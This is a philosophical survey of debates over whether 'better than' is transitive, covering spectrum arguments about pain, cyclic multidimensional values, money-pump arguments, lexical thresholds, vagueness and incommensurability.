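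| Object | Height (inches) | Mass (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because the heights in each pair are close enough that the comparison depends on mass. C is more ertnog than A because it is two inches taller. The objects form a cycle, even though each comparison depends only on the two objects being compared.

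Handfield concludes that someone who denies that outcomes have fixed degrees of goodness must give up either completeness or transitivity. He argues that the numbers representing a complete and transitive ranking would serve as fixed degrees of goodness. He admits that this argument is not decisive, and numbers can indeed represent a ranking without being what makes it true. He would give up completeness rather than transitivity, because many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable and very few accept that betterness is intransitive.

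In the pain spectrum, someone who says that two neighbouring pains are incommensurable has to give up the judgment that the longer one is worse. Appealing to incommensurability therefore means rejecting a step, and does not make all the judgments consistent.

### Fixed values with several dimensions

The ertnog objects have fixed features but form a cycle. Muñoz argues that values could also be fixed and still form a cycle, in which case even the Internal Aspects View would not guarantee transitivity. An outcome's value might stay the same in every comparison but consist of several numbers instead of one. Temkin derives transitivity by assuming that values can be placed on a line, and a scalar reward model is built on the same assumption about the options it scores. Muñoz regards this assumption as separate from the claim that values are fixed, so someone who accepts that claim can still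 reject the assumption.

In his main example, three people must all have the same snack. Each snack's value has three dimensions, one for how good it is for each person:

| Snack | Alan | Betty | Chico | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 | **11** |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 | **7** |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** |

The value of apples is the triple (10, 0, 1), whatever we compare them with. If we compare values by adding up their dimensions, apples are best, then bananas, then cherries. Adding always gives a transitive ranking because it reduces each triple to one number.

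Suppose instead that one value is higher than another when it is higher on most dimensions:

- Apples are better than bananas, because they are better for Alan (10 against 5) and Chico (1 against 0).
- Bananas are better than cherries, because they are better for Alan (5 against 0) and Betty (2 against 1).
- Cherries are better than apples, because they are better for Betty (1 against 0) and Chico (2 against 1).

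The result is a cycle, even though no value has changed and every dimension counts equally in every comparison. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with dimensions of value in place of voters. The dimensions need not be people. Muñoz constructs the same cycle by scoring three philosophers' work for depth, elegance and funniness.

Dice provide a similar example, which Muñoz takes from Temkin's 1987 article. Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, die B has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and die C has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. Rolling two dice together has 36 equally likely results. A beats B in 18 of them and loses in 15, B beats C in 14 and loses in 13, and C beats A in 18 and loses in 15. The numbers on the dice never change, but the relation "is more likely to win than to lose against" forms a cycle.

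Counting dimensions is implausible as a moral principle because it ignores how much better an outcome is on each dimension. Cherries count as better than apples even though Betty and Chico gain only one unit each and Alan loses ten, and they would still count as better if Alan lost ten million. Muñoz agrees, and uses the rule only to show that fixed values do not logically entail transitivity. A persuasive case for cycles needs a rule that depends on the amounts without simply adding them.

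He finds a better candidate in a population version of the spectrum argument. The first of 100 populations has $10^{11}$ people with a quality of life of 100. At each step, the number of people grows tenfold and quality falls by one point. Each population has a two-part value, consisting of its average quality of life and its total well-being. If two averages differ by at least 99 points, the population with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is better. Three of the populations are enough for a cycle:

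| Population | Number of people | Average quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{11}$ | 100 |
| 50 | $10^{60}$ | 51 |
| 100 | $10^{110}$ | 1 |

Population 50 is better than population 1, and population 100 is better than population 50, because in both comparisons the averages are less than 99 points apart and the larger population has more total well-being. But population 1 is better than population 100, because their averages differ by exactly 99.

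This rule is much closer to how people seem to judge spectrum cases, but it has a sharp cut-off. If everyone in population 100 had a quality of life of 1.1 instead of 1, the gap would shrink to 98.9 and that population would be better than population 1. Muñoz calls the rule simplistic and allows that the cut-off could be vague. Still, critics often object that people who keep transitivity and reject a neighbouring comparison draw an arbitrary line, and a believer in cycles may have to draw one too.

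Temkin could object that the rule is just a form of the Essentially Comparative View, since total well-being decides some comparisons and makes no difference to others. He had already made a similar objection to Persson (2014), who argued in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"* that the Internal Aspects View can also lead to failures of transitivity. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) pointed out that if X and Z have different fixed values, Y cannot have the same value as both. People might judge Y equal to each by concentrating on different aspects of Y, but then the value they gave Y would depend on what they were comparing it with. He added that nobody had yet sketched an Internal Aspects View that did not use a numerical scale of goodness.

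Muñoz's triples provide such a sketch. The objection does not affect the snack example, where every dimension counts in every comparison, but it has more force against the population rule. Muñoz replies that a high total is always part of what is good about population 100, even when a large enough gap in quality stops the total from affecting the comparison.

Muñoz treats the example of Alan, Betty and Chico's existence in the same way. Outcome A always has the value (10, –, 5), and a blank in either outcome removes that person's dimension from the comparison. Someone who prefers the Essentially Comparative View could say instead that A's value is 10 when the alternative is B and 5 when the alternative is C. Both descriptions produce the same cycle. Muñoz prefers fixed values because Betty's happiness is surely something good about B, even when the alternative is a world without her. Broome,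 however, holds that two theories of value are equivalent if they agree on every comparison, which would make these two descriptions equivalent.

The argument from meaning excludes cycles only if degrees of goodness lie on a line. If a degree can be a triple, the snacks satisfy both of Huemer's claims and still form a cycle: each triple belongs to its outcome alone, and the better outcome is the one whose triple is higher. Huemer could reply that lying on a line is part of what a degree is, and that a triple only lists the facts from which we work out how good an outcome is. Muñoz regards a triple as a single answer with several parts, like a restaurant review that gives four stars for price and five for taste. But a diner comparing three restaurants still needs some way to weigh price against taste, and betterness can cycle only if the correct way of weighing the dimensions can produce a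 cycle.

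## What follows if betterness can cycle

If betterness can cycle, a person who always prefers the better of two outcomes will have cyclic preferences. A long-standing objection is that such preferences would lead her to waste money.

### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic negotiating a job in 1955. A corrupt dean has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
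|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

An academic is comparing three contracts, A, B and C, which differ in rank and salary. When two salaries are close, she cares more about rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. When they are further apart, she cares more about money, so she prefers C to A. She starts with contract A. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, first A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

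The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she could foresee this. If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. If she ever held B, she would pay to get A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and $20 poorer. She prefers C, so she would refuse. Knowing this at the start, she makes only the first trade, an ordinary purchase in which she pays $20 for something she prefers.

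Foresight does not protect her if the dean changes his offers. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) describes a scheme in which the payment comes first. Applied to the contracts, it works like this:

1. The dean offers to let her keep A and end the negotiation for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge, and the negotiation ends if she accepts.
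3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C at no charge.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, so she would accept B, which she prefers to C. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

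Reasoning backwards usually relies on the questionable assumption that she trusts herself to choose rationally at the third offer, even though she could reach it only by choosing irrationally before. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption with a scheme in which the choice that foresight recommends always ends the negotiation. It assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has not yet made an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. She would then take C, and she would have foreseen this when she refused B. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B was irrational after all. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing to pay was irrational too.

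The scheme works on cycles of any length, including the pain spectrum. Suppose someone who accepts all 26 judgments is due to suffer outcome A, a year of agony. She is first offered a year and a day of the same agony, and accepting ends the offers. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and if she refuses that, for C, and so on to Z, the hangnail. She would accept the last offer because she thinks Z is better than A. Knowing this, she would accept Y at the offer before it, because she thinks Y is better than Z, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier offer back to B. Her first choice is therefore between a year and a day of agony and two years of slightly milder agony, and she takes the year and a day. She would have suffered a day less if she had refused every offer, and only a hangnail if she had refused all but the last.

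### Sticking to a plan

She could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then keep to that decision. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, agrees that nobody could exploit her if she did this, but argues that rationality does not require her to, because it applies to each action separately and not to a whole series.

Gustafsson goes further and argues that none of the usual accounts of sticking to a plan can defend cyclic preferences. The difficulty arises when the dean makes her the third offer, when she has A and could have C. If she still prefers C, she can keep A only by choosing against her own preference. If adopting the plan has made her prefer A, she escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests something was wrong with them. If adopting the plan has made her unable to take C, then she had the extra option of binding herself to the plan at the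 start, which the dean's original scheme did not include.

Someone who accepts cycles may not be much troubled by choosing against a preference, since any option she chooses from a whole cycle is less preferred than another. But at the third offer only A and C are left, so she could take the one she prefers.

She might instead care about keeping her resolutions or not being exploited, so that A with her resolution intact is better to her than C without it. Gustafsson considers this irrational because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the third offer. This is his most disputable reply, since many people value being someone who sticks to decisions.

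The dispute is partly about when two outcomes count as the same. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences only look cyclic. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome involves no cowardice, so it is a different outcome from staying at home instead of mountaineering. But if every difference counted, anyone could defend any series of choices as consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

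### From preferences to value

A further objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much. In one example, a person gets an endless series of offers, each giving her more money than the last, but she must return everything and pay a fee if she accepts them all. An ordinary preference for more money seems to favour accepting every offer, which would leave her poorer. Gustafsson replies that foresight does protect her in this case. If she expected to accept every later offer, she would refuse the first, knowing that accepting it would leave her worse off. So rationality can't require her to accept them all.

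Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter. He holds that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. Rabinowicz is less sure that being open to exploitation proves irrationality. He compares cyclic preferences to having beliefs now that differ from those one expects to have later. A bookmaker can exploit that difference too, with a series of bets, yet it can be reasonable. For example, a person who expects to be drunk tonight, and confident that she can drive, should not share that confidence now.

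Even if cyclic preferences are irrational, concluding that betterness is transitive requires the further premise that a rational person can always prefer the better of two outcomes. If outcomes formed a cycle in Temkin's reason-based sense of "better", people would have most reason to hold irrational preferences. Someone who thinks that reasons and rationality never conflict in this way should conclude that betterness does not cycle, but someone who believes in cycles could accept the conflict. The money pump argument also counts against the 26 judgments about pain only as a set, so it doesn't help in deciding which one to drop.

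### Combining good and bad

A person whose values formed cycles might still have some guidance if she could sort outcomes into good, bad and neutral, because she could at least choose something good over something bad. Nebel argues that the judgments in spectrum arguments threaten even this. The outcomes in the pain spectrum are all bad, and those in the pleasure spectrum are all good, so he combines the two:

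| Outcome | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,663,296 years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | 50,331,648 years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, almost ecstasy | 16,777,216 years, mild |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | 33,554,432 years, slightly less intense |

At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Anyone who accepts the neighbouring comparisons in both original spectrums should think each step makes both the pleasure and the pain worse. Anyone who accepts both end-to-end comparisons should think Z is better than A, because they value three years of ecstasy above any amount of mild pleasure and would suffer any amount of mild pain to avoid a year of agony. For the same reasons, they should think Z is good and A is bad.

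Nebel then adds the *goodness principle*, that whatever is better than something good is itself good. If Z is good, then Y is good, because Y is better than Z. X is better than Y, so X is good too, and the same reasoning continues back to A. But A is bad. The argument does not assume transitivity, so rejecting transitivity does not remove the contradiction.

Someone who keeps all the comparisons must therefore reject the goodness principle. If we go back through the spectrum from Z, which is good, we must eventually reach an outcome that is not good. That outcome is still better than the good outcome we just left.

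People who keep transitivity by rejecting the end-to-end comparisons avoid this problem. They think that enough mild pleasure is better than ecstasy and enough mild pain is worse than agony, so they can judge A good and Z bad, with the outcomes getting steadily worse in between.

### Ways out of Nebel's argument

The goodness principle follows a pattern that seems to hold for many adjectives. If one person is tall and another is taller, the second is also tall by the same standard. Temkin thinks the pattern can fail for adjectives that depend on more than one thing, such as "hairy". He imagines a series of heads, each with many more hairs than the last, spread slightly less evenly. Each seems hairier than the one before, but the final head has a six-inch bald spot and seems bald. If the pattern fails here, some head in the series is hairier than a hairy head but not hairy itself. Nebel finds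 it incredible that a barely noticeable change in the spread could stop a head from being hairy, however much hair was added. If extra hair can make up for unevenness when we compare two heads, it should also count when we judge whether one head is hairy.

Nebel's other argument for the principle concerns desire. If good outcomes are those we ought to want, and better ones are those we ought to prefer, then without the principle a person might have to want one life, prefer a second life to it, and yet not want the second. He thinks this combination is probably impossible, as well as irrational.

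The argument from desire is important because the goodness principle on its own is close to transitivity, the claim in dispute. Suppose a good life is simply one that is better than a neutral life. The principle then implies that if life A is better than life B, and B is better than a neutral life, then A is better than a neutral life. This is an instance of transitivity, so anyone who already rejects transitivity can reject it for the same reason. But they would still have to make sense of a person who wants one life, prefers its neighbour, and does not want the neighbour.

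Another way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that anything is good or bad in itself, just as nobody is tall except by some standard. But the contradiction returns once we fix a standard. Nebel suggests using a world without sentient beings as the standard, so that an outcome is good if it is better than that world and bad if it is worse. Z still seems good and A still seems bad, yet each outcome still seems worse than the one before.

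The most radical way to avoid the contradiction is to make betterness itself depend on a point of reference. Nebel illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Adams. Suppose Helen Keller would have had a happier life if she had not become deaf and blind. Before it happened, there was reason to hope for her sake that she would keep her sight and hearing. But the happier life would have contained very little of what she came to care about, so from the standpoint of the life she had, it is reasonable not to wish for the happier one. Likewise, each comparison in a spectrum might be true from a different standpoint, in which case the comparisons together would not produce a contradiction.

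To test this, Nebel asks us to imagine deciding whether to create a person who would live one of the 26 lives. Nobody is living any of them yet, so we can compare them from the same neutral standpoint, and each step still seems to make the life worse. A believer in cycles could reply that one of the steps is not worse from this standpoint. But someone willing to reject a step here could have rejected one in the original spectrum, with no need to give up transitivity.

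### Choosing when nothing is best

People often choose among many options by comparing two at a time. In Temkin's example, a buyer who has narrowed her choice to seven cars test-drives two, drops the worse one, compares the other with the third car, and continues until she settles on one after six comparisons. If the options form a cycle, her choice depends on which two she compares first. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, a buyer who begins with A and B drops B, then finds that C is better than A, and buys C. A buyer who begins with B and C ends up buying A.

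Considering all three options in a cycle at once does not help. The usual rule is to choose an option only if no available option is better, and this rules out all three because each option is worse than another. Other rules permit a choice, but only by letting a person take one option when a better one is available.

Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that giving up transitivity therefore fails to solve the problem that spectrum arguments raise. It allows a person to keep every comparison in the pain spectrum, but if she must choose one of the 26 outcomes, it does not tell her which. He considers several rules she might use:

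- **Choose the shortest pain, or the mildest.** The first rule selects A and the second selects Z. Each ignores one of the two considerations that produced the cycle.
- **Choose an outcome in the middle,** such as M, where the pain is neither too intense nor too long. M would then have to be better than both of its neighbours, L and N. But the reason for thinking M better than N, that its pain is much shorter and only slightly worse, is equally a reason for thinking L better than M.
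- **Choose the outcome that wins a comparison by the most.** This seems to select Z, because Z is so much better than A. But Y is also much better than A, and it is better than Z as well.

A person who finds one of these rules acceptable could adopt it without giving up transitivity. The only answer that requires believing in cycles is that none of the outcomes is best, and Horta regards this as admitting that the problem has no solution.

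Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, largely agrees that rejecting transitivity would not help anyone choose, but denies that this is a reason to think transitivity is true. If a question has no answer, it is better to know that than to keep looking for one. He suggests that people who cannot rank outcomes might be guided by duties or character instead. But he has doubts about this too, because he and Morten Dahlback developed a spectrum argument that raises similar problems for theories based on duty or virtue.

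Temkin is right that an unwelcome claim can be true. Still, Horta has shown that people who reject transitivity so that they can keep all their judgments and act on them would only be able to keep them. They could act on each judgment when only two outcomes were available, but not on all of them when they had to choose from the whole spectrum.

### Cycles and moral realism

Horta also argues that spectrum cases give reason to doubt moral realism, which Temkin accepts and which holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Horta reasons that if there are such truths, our intuitions are our only access to them. But many people find both transitivity and every comparison in the pain spectrum convincing, and these intuitions are inconsistent. Moral reality is unlikely to be inconsistent, so the intuitions probably do not track it, and then we have no grounds for believing in it.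 Derek Parfit, also a realist, told Temkin that his arguments, if sound, would be the most sceptical argument against moral realism since Hume's.

The inconsistency shows that at least one of the intuitions is false, but not that all of them are unreliable. Horta finds transitivity more convincing than the judgment that torture is worse than any number of mosquito bites, so he gives up the judgment. A realist can do the same, or can give up transitivity instead. To support scepticism, Horta would need to show that only personal preference could settle which of the two to keep.

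Temkin replies that cycles, if they exist, would result from real reasons. He compares them to the dilemma in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which Nazis will murder both of a mother's children unless she chooses one to save. Some realists believe that she ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter, and that neither obligation cancels the other, so she acts wrongly whichever child she chooses. Her situation is tragic only because these reasons are real, since it would not matter what she did if there were no reasons.

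Sophie's reasons also give her some guidance, because letting both children die would be worse than saving either. Likewise, even if the rescue service's three possible rescues in the first example form a cycle, saving nobody is worse than each of them, so the service can rule that out without knowing which rescue to choose.

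## Ways to keep transitivity and reject a step

Anyone who keeps transitivity must hold that at least one of the 26 judgments about pain is mistaken, and ideally should explain why so many people make the mistake. Some philosophers reject the judgment that a hangnail of any length is better than torture, while others reject one or more of the comparisons between neighbouring outcomes. These choices lead to different rankings of the 26 outcomes.

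### Accepting that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture

Giving up the end-to-end comparison leaves the simplest ranking. A is best, B is second, and so on down to Z, which is worst.

Norcross defends this by doubting that anyone can judge the end-to-end comparison directly. He discusses a version with two years of torture in a life of 32 million years. In proportion, that is like 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, though two years sounds like a large part of a life. Spread evenly, the torture would come to ten seconds every five years, and he thinks it would clearly not seem worse than a lifelong hangnail. People also underestimate the hangnail, because it is hard to imagine having one for even a few years. The point about imagination is stronger than the point about proportions, because two years of agony are no less painful in a long life than in a short one, and ten-second bursts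 may be easier to bear than continuous torture.

Norcross offers a counterexample to the claim, which people who keep the end-to-end judgment might make, that only more suffering of the same kind could be worse than torture. He compares a long life that is worth living overall despite two years of torture with a life of tasteless food, tedious work, unfulfilling relationships, a lumpy bed and a permanent hangnail, so dreary that it is not worth living. The first life is better, although the second contains nothing like torture. He accepts that this does not prove that hangnails alone could be worse than torture. The dreary life also lacks most of what makes life good, and that lack might be what outweighs the torture.

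His most direct argument builds two lives of 11,000 years from parts:

| Person | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 2 years of torture and 998 years of bliss | 10,000 years of bliss |
| Bart | 100 years of bliss with a hangnail | 10,900 years of bliss with a hangnail |

Suppose the first parts of the two lives are equally good, because Lisa's is much longer but includes torture, and the second parts are equally good because Bart's extra 900 years make up for the hangnail. The whole lives then seem equally good. But they differ only in that Lisa has two years of torture and Bart has a hangnail throughout, so the lifelong hangnail is not better than the torture. The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but it does assume that equally good parts make equally good wholes, which a defender of the end-to-end judgment could deny.

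Norcross adds that most people already accept deaths in exchange for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States each year and make travel somewhat less convenient, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose one. Those who do would face the same question about a limit of 40 or 30. Norcross argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can tell which victims a lower limit would have saved, since a governor who bombed a city to kill the unidentified survivors of a disaster would act no better than one who first recorded their names. But the speed limit example is about what a government is obliged to do, not which outcome is better. It supports his view of headaches and deaths only if people also think that faster roads with more deaths are a better outcome.

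### Whether anyone can judge very large numbers

Several philosophers share the general doubt about our ability to imagine large amounts, and Pummer (2013) reconstructs their argument in *Intuitions about large number cases*. They argue that comparing torture with a vast amount of hangnail pain requires imagining that amount, which nobody can do, so nobody's intuition about the comparison is reliable. This doubt does not affect every claim about large numbers. We can know that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than a hundred thousand without imagining either number, because more pains of the same kind are worse.

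Pummer grants that nobody can imagine such amounts, but thinks we can predict how we would judge them if we could. Two years of torture seem worse than 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years' worth of hangnail pain. We can imagine these amounts, for example as 128 people who each have a hangnail for a year. If some larger amount would seem worse than the torture, our confidence that the torture is worse should start to fall as the amount grows. According to Pummer, many people's confidence doesn't fall, which suggests that they would make the same judgment about any amount.

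How much it suggests depends on how far away the crucial amount is. Suppose two years of torture are exactly as bad as a billion years of hangnail pain. Then 4 years of hangnail pain are 0.0000004% as bad as the torture, and 128 years are about 0.00001% as bad. Nobody should expect to notice a loss of confidence over that range.

Extrapolation can also support the opposite conclusion. Ten thousand one-minute hangnail pains, about a week's worth, may seem worse than one second of torture. If the same ratio held for any amount of torture, 1.2 million years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people stop accepting the ratio once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, when the numbers are still small enough to imagine.

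Doubts about large numbers do not affect Rachels's migraine example, because it fits into a single day. Someone who keeps transitivity must either reject a step in the example or say that the sufferers were wrong to prefer the longer, milder headache, even though they knew these pains well.

### A line between two kinds of pain

One pain is *lexically worse* than another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. A *lexical threshold* is an intensity above which pains are lexically worse than pains below it. The ranking that avoided the original version of the spectrum argument had a lexical threshold at an intensity of 50.

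Suppose the threshold lies between M and N, and any outcome above it is worse than any below it. Within each group, the longer and milder pain is still worse. From best to worst, the ranking then runs from N to Z and then from A to M. It keeps the end-to-end comparison and 24 of the 25 neighbouring comparisons. But it reverses the comparison between M and N and puts them at opposite ends of the ranking, with N the best of the 26 outcomes and M the worst.

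Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, surveys ways to make such views plausible. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem places a threshold between discomfort and genuine pain. Intensity can rise smoothly across the threshold even though a new kind of badness begins there. For example, one brain circuit might produce discomfort and a second, active only above the threshold, might produce pain. Vinding compares this with the step from a neutral experience to a slightly unpleasant one. No number of neutral experiences is worse than a single unpleasant one, however small the difference between them. The comparison is imperfect, because neutral experiences contain no badness to add up, while thousands of years of discomfort contain a great deal. Vinding replies that none of the badness in discomfort is of the kind that begins at the threshold.

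In the chain of harms that leads from headaches to a death, the most natural place for a threshold is death. Norcross points out that one person's death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Another approach limits how much duration can matter. Temkin once suggested that two years of torture might have a badness of 7, while the badness of a hangnail never exceeds 1 however long it lasts. Norcross shows that such scores cannot match all of Temkin's judgments. If each outcome is worse than the one before, it must have a higher score, so every outcome after the torture, including the hangnail, must score more than 7.

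Scores with a limit do produce a ranking, but they may reject many steps. Suppose intensity falls evenly from 100 in A to 1 in Z, and the badness of a pain that lasts $y$ years is

$$\text{intensity} \times \frac{y}{y+1}.$$

Badness rises from 50 for A to 79 for E, then falls at every step to 1 for Z. E is the worst outcome, Z is the best, and the ranking reverses 21 of the 25 neighbouring comparisons. A formula that approached its limit more slowly would reverse fewer comparisons.

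In his paper on hypersensitivity, Pummer objects that however long a pain lasts, making it vastly longer would surely make it vastly worse. Vinding describes a version that avoids this objection by applying the limit only when we compare a pain with more intense ones. But then how much duration matters depends on what we compare the pain with, which is how Temkin explains the cycle.

### Believers in cycles need a line too

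A threshold allows a barely noticeable drop in intensity to outweigh any increase in duration. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* to intensity, and thinks that limits on the importance of duration also lead to it. He argues that people who give up transitivity and keep all the judgments about pain should find that they are committed to hypersensitivity too. If so, avoiding hypersensitivity is not the good reason to give up transitivity that it seems to be.

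He compares every pain with the same two years of torture, instead of with its neighbour in the sequence. Three years of that torture are worse than two. If extra duration can always make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare neighbours, it should be able to do so here too, so some longer period of slightly milder pain should also be worse than the two years. The same reasoning applies to each further drop, until some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. He reaches this conclusion without assuming that "worse than" is transitive.

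Someone who rejects the conclusion must therefore accept that enough years of pain at some intensity are worse than the torture, but that no number of years at the next lower intensity would be. This boundary is as sharp as a lexical threshold or the cut-off in Muñoz's cyclic rule for populations.

Norcross reaches a similar result by calling a life "miserable" if it is worse than any amount of hangnail pain. The life with torture is miserable and the life with a hangnail is not, so somewhere in the spectrum a miserable life is next to one that isn't. The neighbouring comparisons imply that the miserable life is the better of the two, which is hard to believe.

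A believer in cycles could draw on the Essentially Comparative View to reply that duration matters more between neighbouring pains than in a comparison with torture. They may also suspect that Pummer has reintroduced transitivity in another form. He answers that his principle is weaker than transitivity, because it covers only cases in which a slightly milder and much longer pain replaces another. It also has its own appeal, as a demand to treat like cases alike. Temkin still finds transitivity appealing despite his sympathy for the Essentially Comparative View, and Pummer thinks his principle should keep its appeal in the same way.

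Pummer concludes that the spectrum gives only weak reason to reject transitivity. If he is right, an arbitrary-looking line is not a problem only for views that keep transitivity, which removes one of the main objections to a threshold. But we can't tell from his argument which judgment about pain to drop.

### A line with no exact location

A threshold would also be easier to accept if it had no exact location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes an ancient puzzle about such boundaries. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and it seems that adding one grain can never turn a non-heap into a heap. It follows that two grains are not a heap, nor three, nor a million. Most philosophers attribute the puzzle to the vagueness of the word "heap".

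Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* describes proposals by the philosophers Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash that apply the same idea to pain. On these views, there is a threshold between awful pain and pain that is not awful, but "awful" is vague, so some neighbouring comparisons in the middle of the spectrum are neither definitely true nor definitely false.

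Rachels, Parfit and Temkin all denied that spectrum arguments resemble the paradox of the heap. Rachels and Parfit argued that one grain is supposed to make no difference, while each step in a spectrum makes things definitely better or worse. Temkin argued that the two cases move in opposite directions. Removing grains takes us gradually from a heap towards something that is not a heap. In the pain spectrum, B is worse than A and each later outcome seems worse still, so we appear to be moving away from outcomes that are not worse than A.

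Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers them by constructing a spectrum argument that clearly does depend on vagueness. He defines an artificial relation in which one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. The spectrum starts with a short, ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure is slightly less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, because its total intensity is greater and such a small drop in intensity surely cannot stop a pleasure from being ecstatic. "Outdoes" is transitive, so the last pleasure should outdo the first. But it does not, because the last pleasure is barely noticeable and never ecstatic.

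The argument's only mistake is to assume that a small drop never turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that is not ecstatic. This is the paradox of the heap with "ecstatic" in place of "heap". Yet each step is supposed to make a definite difference and each pleasure seems better than the last, as Rachels, Parfit and Temkin said of their own spectrums. Those features therefore cannot rule out vagueness as the problem with their spectrums.

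Thomas uses a theory of vagueness called *supervaluationism* to explain why the steps seem true. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose the threshold for awful pain could lie between any two neighbours in the pain spectrum. Each of the 25 possible places gives a ranking like the one that began with N and ended with M. Each option is better than the next in 24 of these rankings, all except the one with the threshold between them, but Z is better than A in all 25. Each neighbouring comparison is therefore nearly true, so people understandably accept it, even though the comparisons together imply the false claim that A is better than Z.

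The same rankings provide a reply to Temkin's point about direction. B is worse than A in 24 of them, C in 23, D in 22, and so on to Z, which is worse than A in none. In this sense, the spectrum does move gradually from outcomes worse than A to one that is not.

If the threshold could lie anywhere, the only comparison that holds in all 25 rankings is that Z is better than A. A narrower range gives a more useful partial ranking. Suppose the pains in A to J are definitely awful, those in P to Z are definitely not awful, and the threshold lies somewhere in between. Then the outcomes definitely get worse from A to J and from P to Z, and every outcome in the second group is definitely better than every outcome in the first. K, L, M, N and O have no definite place in the ranking. A person choosing from the whole spectrum could rule out every outcome except K to P.

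Supervaluationists still have to accept that some neighbouring comparison fails, although they deny that any particular one definitely does. They already accept this kind of result for heaps, so the pain spectrum gives them no new problem. But vagueness explains only how the steps could be mistaken, and Thomas simply assumes that their conclusion is unacceptable. In *Sorites on what matters*, Pummer argues against treating spectrum arguments like the paradox of the heap. An important difference, which he notes in an earlier paper, is that nobody who understands "bald" could accept that a head with a single hair is not bald, but many people who understand "worse" accept that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture.

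### Incommensurable neighbours

If "better" is vague, one of two pains may still be better than the other even though there is no fact about which one. Supporters of incommensurability claim instead that neither pain is better and that the two are not equal.

The usual evidence for incommensurability is the *small-improvement argument*. Handfield imagines a man who cannot decide between years of flu and a longer period of migraine. If he thought them equally bad, a small payment for taking the migraine would settle the matter. But he is still reluctant to switch when offered the payment, so he neither prefers one illness nor regards them as equal. The test cannot distinguish this from uncertainty, because a man who believed that one illness was worse, but had no idea which, would also ignore a small payment. Broome's *Incommensurateness is vagueness* argues that apparent cases of incommensurability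 are generally cases of vagueness.

One incommensurable pair is not enough to save transitivity. Suppose that M and N are incommensurable and the other 25 judgments about pain are true. Then N is better than O, and so on to Z; Z is better than A; and A is better than B, and so on to M. By transitivity, N is better than M, so they are not incommensurable. Handfield therefore proposes at least two such pairs.

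Suppose the two pairs are I and J, and Q and R. The 26 outcomes then form two rankings. From best to worst, one runs from R to Z and then from A to I, and the other runs from J to Q. No outcome in one ranking can be better than any outcome in the other. If J were better than A, for example, it would also be better than I, because A is better than I. Surprisingly, Q is therefore neither better nor worse than A, even though its pain is 16 steps milder than the agony in A, given how much longer that pain lasts.

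J and R are the only outcomes that are not worse than some other outcome, so a person choosing freely would pick one of them. If she received offers one at a time and swapped freely between incommensurable outcomes, she could swap R for Q and then Q for S, which is worse than R. Handfield recommends the economist Michael Mandler's rule of keeping what one has unless the alternative is better. Under this rule, she would refuse to swap R for Q. The rule protects her even when she does not know what offers are coming, but it makes the result depend on where she begins. If every other outcome were on offer, she could go from A to R, or from Q to J, and would then stop. Handfield's subject is imaginary, so the example shows only that someone could live by such a partial ranking without obvious irrationality.

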